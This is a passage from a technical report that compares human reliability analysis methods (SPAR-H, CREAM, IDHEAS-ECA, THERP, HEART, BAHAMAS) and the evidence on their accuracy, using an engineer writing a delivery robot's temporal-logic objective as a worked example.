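The lower estimate is probably easier to defend for the lab clause. A multiplier of 50 makes sense in a control room, where crews train with procedures and lose their main support if one is missing, but engineers who write logic rarely work from step-by-step procedures. The higher estimate has some basis for the "until" clause, since a page of worked examples might well have prevented the error. Whaley and colleagues expect most HEPs to fall between 0.0001 and 0.1 for actions taken after an accident begins, so an analyst who gets 0.525 should at least recheck the rating.

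Several bad ratings together can push the product above 1. Suppose a beginner writes the formula, again without a procedure. The multipliers for diagnosis are 10 and 50, and 0.01 × 500 = 5, which can't be a probability. For such cases Whaley and colleagues give a correction, where N is the base rate and M is the product of all the multipliers:

HEP = (N × M) ÷ [N × (M − 1) + 1]

The beginner's HEP for diagnosis becomes 5 ÷ 5.99 ≈ 0.83. The HEP for action is 0.001 × 3 × 50 = 0.15, which needs no correction. The combined HEP is 0.83 + 0.15 − 0.12 ≈ 0.86.

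The correction keeps the HEP below 1, but if analysts use it only when the product exceeds 1, slightly worse conditions can halve the estimate. With a base rate of 0.01, multipliers with a product of 99 give an uncorrected HEP of 0.99. Multipliers with a product of 101 give 1.01, which the correction reduces to about 0.5. This hardly matters for a plant, where either HEP is alarming, but it makes SPAR-H a poor tool for ranking tasks that are all difficult.

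Available time can lower the estimate. The engineer has no deadline, so an analyst might rate her time as expansive and multiply the HEP for diagnosis by 0.01, which reduces the total from 0.011 to about 0.0011. Whaley and colleagues are wary of very low estimates that rest on plenty of time. They argue that what matters is the chance of a mistake that prevents any further effort to get it right, and they point out that the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours. Extra time would not help an engineer who believes that F means "always", because she would see no reason to recheck her formula.

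Like THERP, SPAR-H is no help with forgotten requirements, because Whaley and colleagues assume that the analyst has already identified the failure.

### CREAM: what kind of thinking failed

The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, divides thinking more finely. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists it alongside THERP as a typical way to quantify human error.

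CREAM has a basic version, which gives only a broad range for a whole task, and an extended version, which gives an HEP for each step. In the extended version, the analyst lists the steps and decides which of four mental functions each one depends on: observation, interpretation, planning or execution. The analyst then picks the likeliest way for that function to fail. There are 13 failure types, each with a nominal probability. These five seem closest to writing a clause:

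| Function | Failure type | Nominal probability | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.09 to 0.6 |
| Interpretation | Decision error | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Planning | Inadequate plan | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Execution | Action of the wrong type | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Execution | Missed action | 0.03 | 0.025 to 0.04 |

The analyst adjusts each probability for nine "common performance conditions", such as working conditions, available time and training:

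Adjusted probability = nominal probability × weight₁ × weight₂ × … × weight₉

The weight of a condition depends on the function it affects. For example, inadequate training multiplies failures of interpretation by 5 but failures of execution by only 2. This distinction makes sense for formulas, because poor training in logic is more likely to make an engineer misunderstand "until" than mistype it.

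For the robot's engineer, let every weight be 1 and treat each clause as a step that depends on interpretation. An analyst could say that she understands both sentences and might choose the wrong operator, which is a decision error. Or the analyst could say that she might misunderstand what the sentence requires, which is a faulty diagnosis. For the two clauses together:

- Decision error: 1 − (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.02
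- Faulty diagnosis: 1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 0.36

The estimates differ by a factor of 18, yet the two failures can produce the same formula. An engineer who writes F(closed → ¬lab) may have misread the requirement or chosen the wrong operator, and often nobody could tell which without asking her. In a control room, it is easier to tell whether the crew misidentified a leak or identified it correctly and then chose the wrong response, because the crew usually says what it thinks is happening before it acts.

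### IDHEAS-ECA: the regulator's newer method

The NRC's current project is IDHEAS-ECA, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) present in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. They built it on the general framework they had published the year before. According to Hunter, Pan and colleagues, the NRC has begun to use it and is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA.

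IDHEAS-ECA starts from five "macrocognitive functions", broad kinds of mental work that people do on the job. They are detecting information, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action and coordinating between teams. Failure of each function is a cognitive failure mode. The analyst decides which modes could make the task fail and finds a probability for each. The overall HEP also includes the chance that time runs out:

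HEP = 1 − (1 − Pₜ) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Here Pₜ is the chance of running out of time, and P₁, P₂ and so on belong to the failure modes. The probability of each mode begins with a base value, which depends on how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Other performance-influencing factors, such as training or fatigue, then increase it:

P = base value × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

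Each w is the weight of one factor. The formula can also include terms for interactions between factors and for recovery, which have no effect at their default value of 1.

IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases from each factor, whereas HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM multiply their factors. With two factors weighted 5 and 10, multiplication makes an error 50 times likelier, while IDHEAS-ECA makes it 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 times likelier. Its estimates therefore grow more slowly as an analyst lists more problems, so counting the same problem twice inflates them less. Adding rather than multiplying is open to question, and the NRC has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for it.

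Writing the robot's formula is easier to divide into functions than to match to a HEART task type. Making sense of the operator's sentences is understanding, choosing logical operators is deciding, and typing is carrying out the action. No other team is involved, and Pₜ is zero because there is no deadline. The analyst still has to judge whether understanding could fail. One analyst might leave it out because the operator's sentences look plain, while another might include it because "until" in the formula requires a delivery and the English doesn't.

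The effect of this choice shows up even with borrowed numbers. The figures here are SPAR-H's base rates, 0.01 for each function that involves thinking and 0.001 for carrying out the action. They are stand-ins and not IDHEAS-ECA's own values:

- Deciding and acting: 1 − (0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.011
- Understanding, deciding and acting: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.021

In a real analysis, the rating of the scenario's familiarity could change the result much more. The NRC's report comes with worksheets, three worked examples, the error data behind the probabilities and software that does the arithmetic. The data are an advantage over the older methods because an analyst can look up which studies support a value and check whether any of them examined a task similar to writing logic.

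### The estimates side by side

The lower codings give similar estimates, between 0.6 and 2 percent, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the methods are not fully independent. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers come from THERP, and its designers calibrated its base rates against other methods. The illustrative figure for IDHEAS-ECA uses SPAR-H's rates. HEART is the most independent of the group, but its 2 percent estimate assumes that writing temporal logic is routine work needing little skill, which most engineers would dispute.

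The higher codings give error probabilities from 2.1 to 53 percent. HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM all exceed a third when the analyst describes the same engineer as facing something she doesn't fully understand. The methods therefore cover such work, but the analyst has to decide beforehand whether the task is of this kind, and that decision largely determines the estimate.

A more careful analyst might code the clauses separately, treating the lab clause as routine and the "until" clause as difficult. HEART then gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.83) ≈ 0.19 without any error-producing conditions, and CREAM gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.21. These are probably the most reasonable codings of this engineer's work, though the results may well be close by luck. SPAR-H still gives about 0.53 if the missing procedure counts only for the "until" clause.

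Each estimate below is the probability of at least one translation error in the whole formula before anyone reviews it. The third column shows the unit to which the analyst assigned probabilities.

| Method | Estimates | Unit | Choice that moved the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.6% and 7.5% | Whole formula (lower), each symbol (higher) | What counts as an item |
| HEART | 2% and 44% | Whole formula | Routine task or complex task |
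| SPAR-H | 1.1% and 53% | Whole formula, split into diagnosis and action | Whether the missing procedure matters |
| CREAM | 2% and 36% | Each clause | Decision error or faulty diagnosis |
| IDHEAS-ECA, with SPAR-H's base rates | 1.1% and 2.1% | Whole formula, split by mental function | Whether understanding could fail |

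## How accurate are these methods in the settings they were built for?

Nobody knows which estimate for the robot's formula is right, because nobody has counted that engineer's errors. Researchers have counted plant operators' errors, and they have tested human reliability analysis (HRA) by comparing its estimates with those counts. They have also given several teams the same task to analyze, to see whether the teams' estimates agree.

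### Two early tests

In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, tested how closely different teams' estimates agreed. Fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed two cases from a nuclear plant. One was a routine testing and maintenance job, in which an error might disable equipment without anyone noticing. The other was a disturbance during operation, in which the operators had to work out what was wrong and correct it. A. Poucet, who reported the results in 1989, found that the estimates differed widely, even between teams that used the same method. Some of the disagreement arose because the teams modelled the same job in different ways, before they looked up any numbers.

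The teams at Ispra had no observed error rates to compare their estimates with, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that they were right. In 1997, Barry Kirwan and several colleagues published a test in which 30 British analysts estimated human error probabilities (HEPs) for 30 tasks with known error rates. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method that Kirwan had developed for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the known rate. Analysts also tended to give higher estimates for tasks with higher error rates. No method was clearly more accurate than the others.

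A factor of 10 is a generous margin. An estimate of 2 percent counts as accurate if the true rate is anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent. An analyst who ignored the tasks and always wrote 0.01 would be within a factor of 10 of every HEP between 0.001 and 0.1, the range Kishani and Asadi gave for several industries. The link between the estimates and the known rates is therefore better evidence than the 72 percent figure, because that analyst's estimates would show no such link.

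### Fourteen crews at Halden

A much larger study used a full-scale research simulator of a nuclear control room at Halden, in Norway. The NRC's summary, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), describes how 14 crews of licensed operators worked through four simulated accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, using methods that included THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the Halden staff wrote up the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

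Two of the accidents began with a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The crew had to find and isolate the leaking generator, cool and depressurise the reactor, and stop the emergency injection of water. The other two began when the steam generators lost their water supply. A crew that could not restore the supply had to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. In each pair, one accident was simple and the other was complicated by extra faults, such as gauges that gave false readings. The analysts had to predict the chance of each of 15 failures, such as not isolating the leaking generator.

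The teams' estimates for the same event varied a great deal. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a paper on this study and its American successor, reports that with the highest and lowest estimates for each event removed, the rest still differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the burst tubes and about 10 for the lost water supply. The spread for the lost water supply may be smaller because the teams had learned from seeing how their first-round predictions turned out.

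No method's estimates were consistently high or low. A team could produce one of the highest estimates for one event and one of the lowest for another. This is a problem for regulators, who often assume that a simple method gives cautious estimates and use it to screen out errors that don't matter. The NRC concluded that there might be no method suitable for this, and gave SPAR-H as an example. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate for the robot's formula cannot get one just by choosing a certain method.

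The clearest misses came on the hardest events, which many teams underestimated. One team, from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, used the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure (ASEP), a simplified version of THERP. The NRC gives four of its estimates alongside what the crews did:

| Task | Crews that failed | ASEP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Depressurise the reactor, simple version | 1 of 14 (7%) | 0.4% |
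| Depressurise the reactor, complex version | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2.5% |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes, when its indicator wrongly shows it closed | All | 2.5% |
| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry, having missed an earlier deadline | 0 of 7 | 31% |

The first three estimates are low largely because the team left out errors of diagnosis, assuming that a crew working through the right procedure had already understood the situation. An analyst makes a similar choice when deciding whether the robot's engineer could misunderstand the operator's sentences. In the later scenarios the team included diagnosis, and its predictions improved overall, although the fourth estimate was much too high.

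Most other teams also overestimated the probability of failure in that fourth event. They followed THERP's rules for dependence, under which a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. But all seven crews that missed the first deadline started bleed and feed soon afterwards, probably because the worsening conditions gave them new cues. THERP's rules are based on whether the same people are using the same procedure in the same place, and give little weight to what those people might learn in the meantime.

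The failure counts also need careful reading, because the researchers set stricter deadlines than many risk assessments do, and a number of the crews that missed a deadline still brought the accident under control. Some crews also succeeded by chance. In the complex version of the lost water supply, two of the three water-level gauges stuck above the level at which crews should start bleed and feed. Of the ten crews with usable results, three started in time, but two of those had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which is a separate reason for starting. Only the third succeeded by spotting the faulty gauges.

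The analysts often understood the events better than their HEPs reflected. Some teams correctly identified many of the difficulties the crews would face but still gave a low HEP. Others gave HEPs that differed by less than a factor of 10 between events in which no crew failed and events in which most did. The NRC thought that these teams had probably not checked whether their finished lists of HEPs made sense together, which would have taken very little effort.

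### Several teams, one method

At Halden only SPAR-H had more than one team, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the people using them. A later US study assigned more than one team to each of the main methods. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that nine teams took part. Two used ASEP, two SPAR-H, and two ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), in which analysts develop detailed stories of how a crew could fail. The other three used combinations of methods, two of them a package from the Electric Power Research Institute. Unlike the Halden analysts, all nine teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors.

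Four crews of five operators then ran three scenarios on the plant's own training simulator. All four failed to protect the reactor's coolant pumps in time after the pumps lost their cooling. Three failed to deal with a burst tube that followed a loss of water supply. All four started bleed and feed, and all three crews with usable results dealt with an ordinary burst tube.

For most of these events, teams using the same method produced estimates within about a factor of 10 of each other. Liao and colleagues had expected less agreement, based on the Halden results. They thought the plant visits and the experience some analysts had gained in the first study might have helped. Teams using SPAR-H disagreed with each other more than teams using the other methods did. But each method had only two or three teams, which is too few to say with confidence which method is the most consistent.

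The teams disagreed most about the easiest event, the ordinary burst tube. All of them gave it their lowest HEP, but the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues took this as a sign that analysts don't agree on what the HEP should be when conditions are generally good. The lower estimates for the robot's formula, from about 0.6 to 2 percent, depend on a baseline HEP for such conditions.

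Teams using the same method disagreed mostly over decisions that the method's instructions had left to them. They had to decide how finely to divide the task, how to rate each performance shaping factor, and whether the crew would notice and correct an error. They also had to judge how long the operators would take, and with some methods a small change in the time available makes a large difference to the HEP. When a method had no factor for a problem the crew faced, some analysts stretched another factor to cover it. A more detailed analysis usually helped a team understand the accident better, but it didn't reliably give a more accurate number.

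A team can also reach a reasonable total for the wrong reasons. One ASEP team attributed most of the risk in the bleed-and-feed event to carrying out the action, although the hard part was realising that it was necessary. A plant that acted on this analysis might have improved the controls when it needed to improve the training.

### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Many HEPs in the tables are far below the failure rates that these studies could measure. If a task's true HEP were 0.003, one of the Handbook's standard estimates, the chance that all of 14 crews would succeed would be 0.997¹⁴, or about 96 percent. If the true HEP were 0.0001, the chance would be 99.9 percent. Fourteen successes would be likely in either case, so they can't show which HEP is right, even though one is thirty times the other.

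The researchers therefore calculated a range of plausible HEPs for each event. They used a Bayesian update, which starts with a broad distribution of possible values and adjusts it to fit the observations. For the accidents with a lost water supply, they started with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that assumes very little. If *f* of *n* crews fail, the result is a beta distribution with parameters *f* + 0.5 and *n* − *f* + 0.5, and its mean is:

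(*f* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution:

| Crews that failed | Mean | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 0.03 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.0002 to 0.17 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.33 |

(The NRC prints 0.16 as the upper bound for one failure in ten, but the distribution gives 0.33.)

Nearly all the predictions for the easier burst-tube events at Halden fell within the bounds, but this is weak support for the methods. If none of ten crews fails, the upper bound is about a thousand times the lower, so predictions of 0.0005 and 0.15 both fall within the bounds. With seven failures in ten, the upper bound is only about twice the lower, because a failure is far more informative than a success when failures are rare. The researchers disregarded the mean because, with so few crews, it depends mostly on the starting distribution.

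Adding more crews would narrow the bounds only slowly. As a rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a failure make any rate above 3/*n* implausible, so showing that an HEP is below 0.003 takes about 1,000 attempts without an error. To reach that number, the 14 Halden crews would each have had to run the same scenario about 70 times, and they would have learned the scenario well before the last run.

The researchers also ranked the events by difficulty, based on delays, confusion and near misses as well as failures. This ranking separates events that have identical failure counts. It is partly subjective, and a crew that struggles but succeeds may not be as close to failure as it looks.

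### Simulator databases

Operators train on simulators throughout their careers, so their training sessions could supply far more observations than a special experiment. The NRC collects data from these sessions in a database called SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application). Each record includes the training staff's description of the task conditions and how the crew performed. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), a framework for collecting simulator records and estimating HEPs from them. With either approach, researchers can count opportunities for error as well as errors, which Swain and Guttmann could not do with the plant reports available to them.

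Similarly, the Halden researchers first ran studies to evaluate the methods, then began providing data to help analysts understand how people perform in different conditions (Bye, 2018, *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*).

These records should eventually narrow the bounds for common control-room tasks. But researchers have to pool tasks that differ in their details to get large samples, and the average may not describe any of those tasks well. Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which could make them more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

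Progress since then seems to have been gradual. In their 2025 review, Xiao and colleagues still list scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the main obstacles to reducing human error. They see promise in combining HRA with models of human thinking and with AI that monitors operators for signs of fatigue or overload. But they say this would need richer data and rigorous validation, so it does not yet make existing HEPs more accurate.

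### Does context matter more than the task?

Some critics think that better data for each type of task would not fix the main problem. Ed Dougherty, an American risk analyst, argued in 1990 that the existing methods neglected people's situations and how they understood them, and he called for a second generation of methods. Erik Hollnagel built CREAM around a similar argument, that the conditions of work largely determine how people perform, and he later questioned whether "human error" was a useful category at all. On this view, an analysis should start with those conditions rather than with a table that assigns an HEP to "reading a meter" or "writing an item".

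The results from the leaking relief valve task at Halden support them. Every crew had to shut off the leak within five minutes. The indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed for half of the crews, and all of them failed. None of the other crews, whose indicator correctly showed it as open, failed. The search for the leaking steam generator showed a similar but smaller difference. At most one of the 14 crews failed in the simple version, but seven failed when the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing.

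THERP and SPAR-H do adjust for poor displays, but the analyst has to anticipate the problem and realise how much it matters. The Mexican team had a description of both versions of the valve event and still did not recognise how different they were.

Teams that used context-based methods, such as ATHEANA and the French method MERMOS, gave richer accounts of how crews might fail, and these accounts often matched what the crews did. But the teams' HEPs were not consistently more accurate. They had to use expert judgement to turn each account into a probability, and two experts who agree on the account may still choose different numbers. The critics seem to be right about why people fail, but they haven't shown that starting from the context gives more accurate probabilities of failure.

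Defenders of HRA usually argue that a risk assessment needs to show which errors matter most, so that plant staff can deal with those first, and that it can do this without exact probabilities. Swain and Guttmann claimed little more than this for their tables, and Rook had used error rates in the same way on the assembly line.

The evidence for this defence is mixed. Taken together, the estimates at Halden ranked the four hardest burst-tube events correctly but did not clearly separate the other five, and individual teams often got the order wrong. In the American study, most teams ranked the events correctly, although some reversed the two hardest. So analysts can probably tell a very hard task from an easy one, but finer rankings are much less reliable. Even a correct ranking isn't enough to decide whether a formula is safe to use, because the less risky of two formulas may still be wrong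 too often.

### The tested range

The NRC considers its results mainly valid for control-room actions, though it expects the general findings to be relevant to other uses of HRA. That is reasonable for the findings about analysts, because analysts in any industry will have to interpret vague instructions. It does not support a particular HEP for a task that nobody has observed. Boring and Gertman note that even within nuclear power, the methods have historically not accounted for severe plant damage, a lack of real-time information, or a crew's ability to improvise.

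Kirwan's 30 tasks and the routine maintenance case at Ispra extend the range a little, but Ispra tested only agreement between analysts. The two simulator studies cover the following:

- **People:** crews of trained, licensed operators, working together.
- **Workplace:** the control room of a pressurised water reactor, on a full-scale simulator.
- **Situation:** the response to an accident that begins with a fault inside the plant while the reactor is at full power.
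- **Tasks:** isolating a leaking steam generator, cooling and depressurising the reactor, stopping emergency injection, shutting off a leaking valve, starting bleed and feed, and protecting the coolant pumps.
- **Guidance:** written emergency procedures that the crews had trained with, although some scenarios did not fit them.
- **Time:** deadlines from about a minute to three hours.
- **Success:** criteria that the researchers set beforehand and could check against the simulator's records.
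- **Error rates:** mainly failure probabilities above about 0.1, since the studies had too few crews to test lower ones.

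## What happened when analysts applied the methods to software and engineering design?

Writing an objective is more like developing software or designing a structure than handling an accident in a control room. The author produces a document, and an error in it can stay hidden for months. Several groups have used human reliability analysis (HRA), or ideas from it, to estimate errors in such work. The most developed attempt comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which also produced SPAR-H.

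### From human error to software failure

Nuclear plants are replacing analogue control equipment with digital systems, so their risk assessments need failure probabilities for software. A new system has no operating record from which to estimate them. In *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020) proposed BAHAMAS (Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software). They assumed that software failures are caused by faults in the software, and that those faults are caused by human errors during development. On that assumption, an analyst who can estimate the probability of the human error can use it to estimate the probability of failure.

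Idaho National Laboratory's *Introduction* to the current version sets the steps out as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it:

1. People make errors in any of six stages of development: concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and maintenance.
2. Reviews and tests remove some of the resulting defects.
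3. The defects that remain are of different types, such as timing defects.
4. Each type makes some kinds of software failure more likely than others.

For human errors, the analyst lists the tasks in each stage and decides whether each task could involve errors of diagnosis, omission or commission. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction* gives a median human error probability (HEP) and an error factor (EF) for each type of error. The means below follow from those two values.

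| Kind of error | Median HEP | EF | Mean HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, new problem | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.00085 |
| Diagnosis, simple or well-understood problem | 0.00001 | 30 | 0.000085 |
| Omission | 0.003 | 5 | 0.0048 |
| Commission | 0.003 | 5 | 0.0048 |
| Omission or commission | 0.006 | 5 | 0.0097 |

The mean for diagnosis is much higher than the median because the distribution is lognormal, with a long tail of high values. If σ is the standard deviation of the HEP's logarithm, then:

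mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

For diagnosis, σ is 2.0676, so the mean error probability is e^2.137, or about 8.5, times the median. For omission, σ is 0.978 and the mean is 1.6 times the median. When an analyst quotes "1 in 10,000" for an error of diagnosis, that figure is the median, and the expected number of errors in 10,000 such tasks is between eight and nine.

### Treating a meeting as a plant emergency

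The HEP for diagnosis comes from a table in the final version of Swain and Guttmann's Handbook. The table is for control-room crews working out what has gone wrong in a reactor, and its values depend on how long the crew has had. Idaho National Laboratory justifies using it for software by saying that defining a project is like diagnosing an abnormal event, because each project is a new problem. Bao and colleagues used the value for 60 minutes because an hour seemed a reasonable length for a meeting to define a system's scope. The table gives 0.001 for 30 minutes, so assuming a half-hour meeting would have made the HEP ten times as high.

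The comparison between operating crews and design meetings is weak. A crew has alarms and gauges, and a wrong diagnosis usually produces new symptoms, which probably helped the Halden crews recover after a missed deadline. Designers in a meeting get no such warning if they forget that the delivery robot must keep clear of people.

The order of the resulting HEPs is also surprising, because at the median, misunderstanding a new project is 30 times less likely than leaving out an item. In SPAR-H, by contrast, the base error rate for diagnosis is ten times the rate for action. Most engineers would probably agree that working out what a system should do is harder than writing it down.

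BAHAMAS uses THERP's default error probability of 0.003 for omission and commission. Idaho National Laboratory explains that THERP gives no guidance on creating technical documents or code. That is true of code, but the THERP Handbook does have a table on preparing written procedures. Using that table would hardly change the result, because it also gives 0.003. Its bounds are 0.001 and 0.01, while an error factor of 5 gives 0.0006 and 0.015.

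If an analyst treats the robot's formula as one task open to all three kinds of error, the laboratory's combined distribution gives a median error probability of about 0.007 and a mean of about 0.010, before any review. This is close to the 0.006 that THERP gave for the whole formula, but it does not confirm that estimate, because nearly all of the laboratory's result comes from the same default value.

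### A result that hardly depends on the error probabilities

Bao and colleagues tried the first version of their method on a digital system that shuts down a reactor. They wanted to estimate the probability that a processor would fail to send the shutdown signal when needed.

Bao and colleagues divided the writing of the software's requirements into eight tasks, from defining the scope to communicating the design specifications. They assigned a human error probability (HEP) of 0.0001 to five tasks and 0.006 to the other three. If the tasks were independent and nobody reviewed them, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.018. After they allowed for reviewers and for the influence of one task on the next, the chance was 0.00016, less than a hundredth as high. They gave each reviewer the same HEP as the person who had done the task, and had no data on how well such reviewers perform.

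They then had to turn the chance of a fault into a chance of failure. They did this by comparing the system with typical safety software:

failure probability = typical failure probability × (chance of a fault in this system ÷ chance of a fault in typical software)

Analysts estimated one software system's failure probability by adjusting the figure for typical software. For the typical figure, they started with an assumed distribution and updated it with operating records that showed no failures in 4,457 demands, which gave 0.000204. They then used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) to estimate the chance of a fault, which was 0.00943 for this system and 0.0103 for typical software. Multiplying 0.000204 by the ratio of those two chances gave a failure probability of 0.000187 for the system.

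The HRA's only effect was therefore to lower the typical figure by about 8 percent. If THERP's fault probabilities were all ten times too high, the ratio and the result would be almost the same. *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2021) happens to illustrate this with the same case. Its fault probabilities are a quarter higher, 0.01179 and 0.01285, apparently because it counts five sources of faults instead of four, but its failure probability is again 0.000187.

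Even the 8 percent came from an assumption. Bao and colleagues had no system to examine, so they used the same task list for both cases and assumed that some reviewers were more independent in one of them. Shorthill and colleagues note that nobody had published how the software was implemented, which means nobody could have counted its defects.

Both groups compared their results with IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic control systems. They considered the results consistent with its strictest level, which they give as a failure probability of 0.0001 or less on each demand. But their figure of 0.000187 is above that limit, and only their figure for all the processors failing together, about 0.000009, is below it. The comparison would be poor evidence in any case, because they had used the same limit to choose their starting distribution.

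Shorthill and colleagues acknowledged some of the weaknesses. They called THERP "aging" and thought another HRA method might suit software development better. They also assumed that a system's reliability can be predicted by comparing the quality of its development with that of existing systems, and said that verification and validation would be needed to determine the effect of this assumption.

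### The current version

The current version no longer scales its result to an operating record, so the HEPs now affect the answer directly. Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* gives this equation for the chance that a stage leaves behind a defect of a certain type:

P(defect remains) = P(human error) × G × e^(−4 × TC × R)

G is the share of defects of that type. R is the average number of reviews per task. TC ("trigger coverage") is the proportion of relevant checks that the reviewers carry out, such as looking for rare situations or conflicts with the design.

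Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, derived the values of G from three published datasets of about 5,100 real defects in eight types. Algorithm defects made up 53 percent of the defects found in code inspections, and documentation defects were the most common type in design reviews, at 29 percent. These figures show what kinds of defects people make. The data include no count of the opportunities to make a defect, so the estimate of how often people make them still comes entirely from THERP.

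Because of the exponential term, one complete review divides the probability by e⁴, or about 55, and two divide it by about 3,000. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that future research might support a different curve, and that their results don't capture this uncertainty. The ranges they report are therefore too narrow.

The last step uses a table in Idaho National Laboratory's *Software Failure Modes*. In that table, an algorithm defect has a 22 percent chance of making the software omit a necessary action and a 53 percent chance of making it take an unnecessary one. For documentation defects, each of the four kinds of failure has a probability of 25 percent, plus or minus 25 points, so the table doesn't help predict which kind will occur.

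Suppose an analyst applies all this to the robot's formula and counts F in place of G as an algorithm defect. Entering a closed lab is an unnecessary action, so with one complete review:

0.0067 × 0.53 × (1 ÷ 55) × 0.53 ≈ 0.00003

This is about 1 in 30,000. A second review would reduce it to less than 1 in a million. Nobody has counted errors in enough formulas to support either figure.

The BAHAMAS equations assume that every remaining defect causes a failure. This assumption is cautious, but it treats a robot that passes the closed lab every hour the same as one that passes it once a year.

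None of these case studies compares the predicted defects with actual defect counts. Shorthill and colleagues describe the analyses in their 2024 report as demonstrations based on limited design and testing information. Wang, Shorthill and colleagues have since built BAHAMAS into a web application, described in *A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems*. The application will make the estimates easier to produce, but it won't add evidence that they are accurate.

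### Other ways to count faults

Carol Smidts, Martin Stutzke and Robert Stoddard took a similar approach in 1998. They identified ways each step of software development could go wrong and estimated the probability of each failure with a Bayesian calculation, which let them include data from projects that were only partly similar. They presented it as an approach for others to develop, and left open how accurate its predictions would be.

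Stutzke and Smidts followed this in 2001 with a model of how developers introduce and remove faults. It includes faults that people add while trying to fix others, which matters for anyone who revises a formula after a trial run. They took the model's parameters from published data and suggested using an HRA technique based on expert ratings to adjust them for experience and schedule pressure. Their example, a small program, shows how the model works but doesn't establish its accuracy.

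A barrier model is a simpler approach, in which each stage of development adds faults, each check stops some of them, and the rest remain at release. A company can estimate how many faults each stage adds and each check stops from its own past projects, so it doesn't need human error probabilities from nuclear plants. But those projects must be similar enough to the new one, and few organisations have kept records of the errors in their temporal formulas.

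The number of faults at release can then give a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, and somebody removes it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), so it contributes λe^(−λT) to the expected failure rate. This is highest when λ is 1/T, because a more active fault would probably have shown itself by then and a less active one seldom matters. For N faults, the limit is:

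expected failure rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

If the expected number of faults in the robot's formula is 0.02 and the robot has run for 1,000 hours, the limit is about 0.000007 failures per hour. Unlike BAHAMAS, this calculation allows for faults that rarely or never cause failures. But it works only if the conditions of use stay the same and somebody recognises each failure. If the robot enters the closed lab at night and nobody notices, the 1,000 hours can't be used to calculate the limit.

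### Predicting the defect instead of its probability

In 2023, Fuqun Huang and Lorenzo Strigini published HEDF, a method meant to predict which defects programmers would make. Analysts read the requirements and look for situations known to provoke certain errors. One such error is the post-completion error, in which people forget a last step because they have already achieved their main goal, as when they leave the original in a photocopier.

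Huang and Strigini tested HEDF on programs written by 55 people in a programming competition. Five analysts predicted defects from the requirements alone. The programs contained 22 types of defect, and the analysts had predicted the exact place and form of seven. These seven were the common ones and accounted for about three quarters of all the defects. This is better evidence than any available for BAHAMAS, because Huang and Strigini compared the predictions with real defects. But it comes from one small set of programs, and predicting that a defect will occur doesn't estimate how many people will make it.

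Huang had earlier measured how often programmers make a post-completion error. The task ended with a small requirement that the main job didn't depend on, and 23 of 55 programmers (42 percent) left it out. That rate is about 140 times the 0.003 probability the Handbook gives for an omission.

The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Huang's task contained a known trap and the Handbook's value is for routine work. Swain warned that working error rates could be a hundred times lower than experimental ones, which would reduce 42 percent to about 0.004. But he was writing about weapons work, and nobody has shown that his warning holds for programmers. Huang's figure does show that an average HEP can be badly wrong for a particular requirement. An analyst using HEDF on the robot's objective would probably pick out the word "until", which implicitly requires a delivery.

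### Structural design

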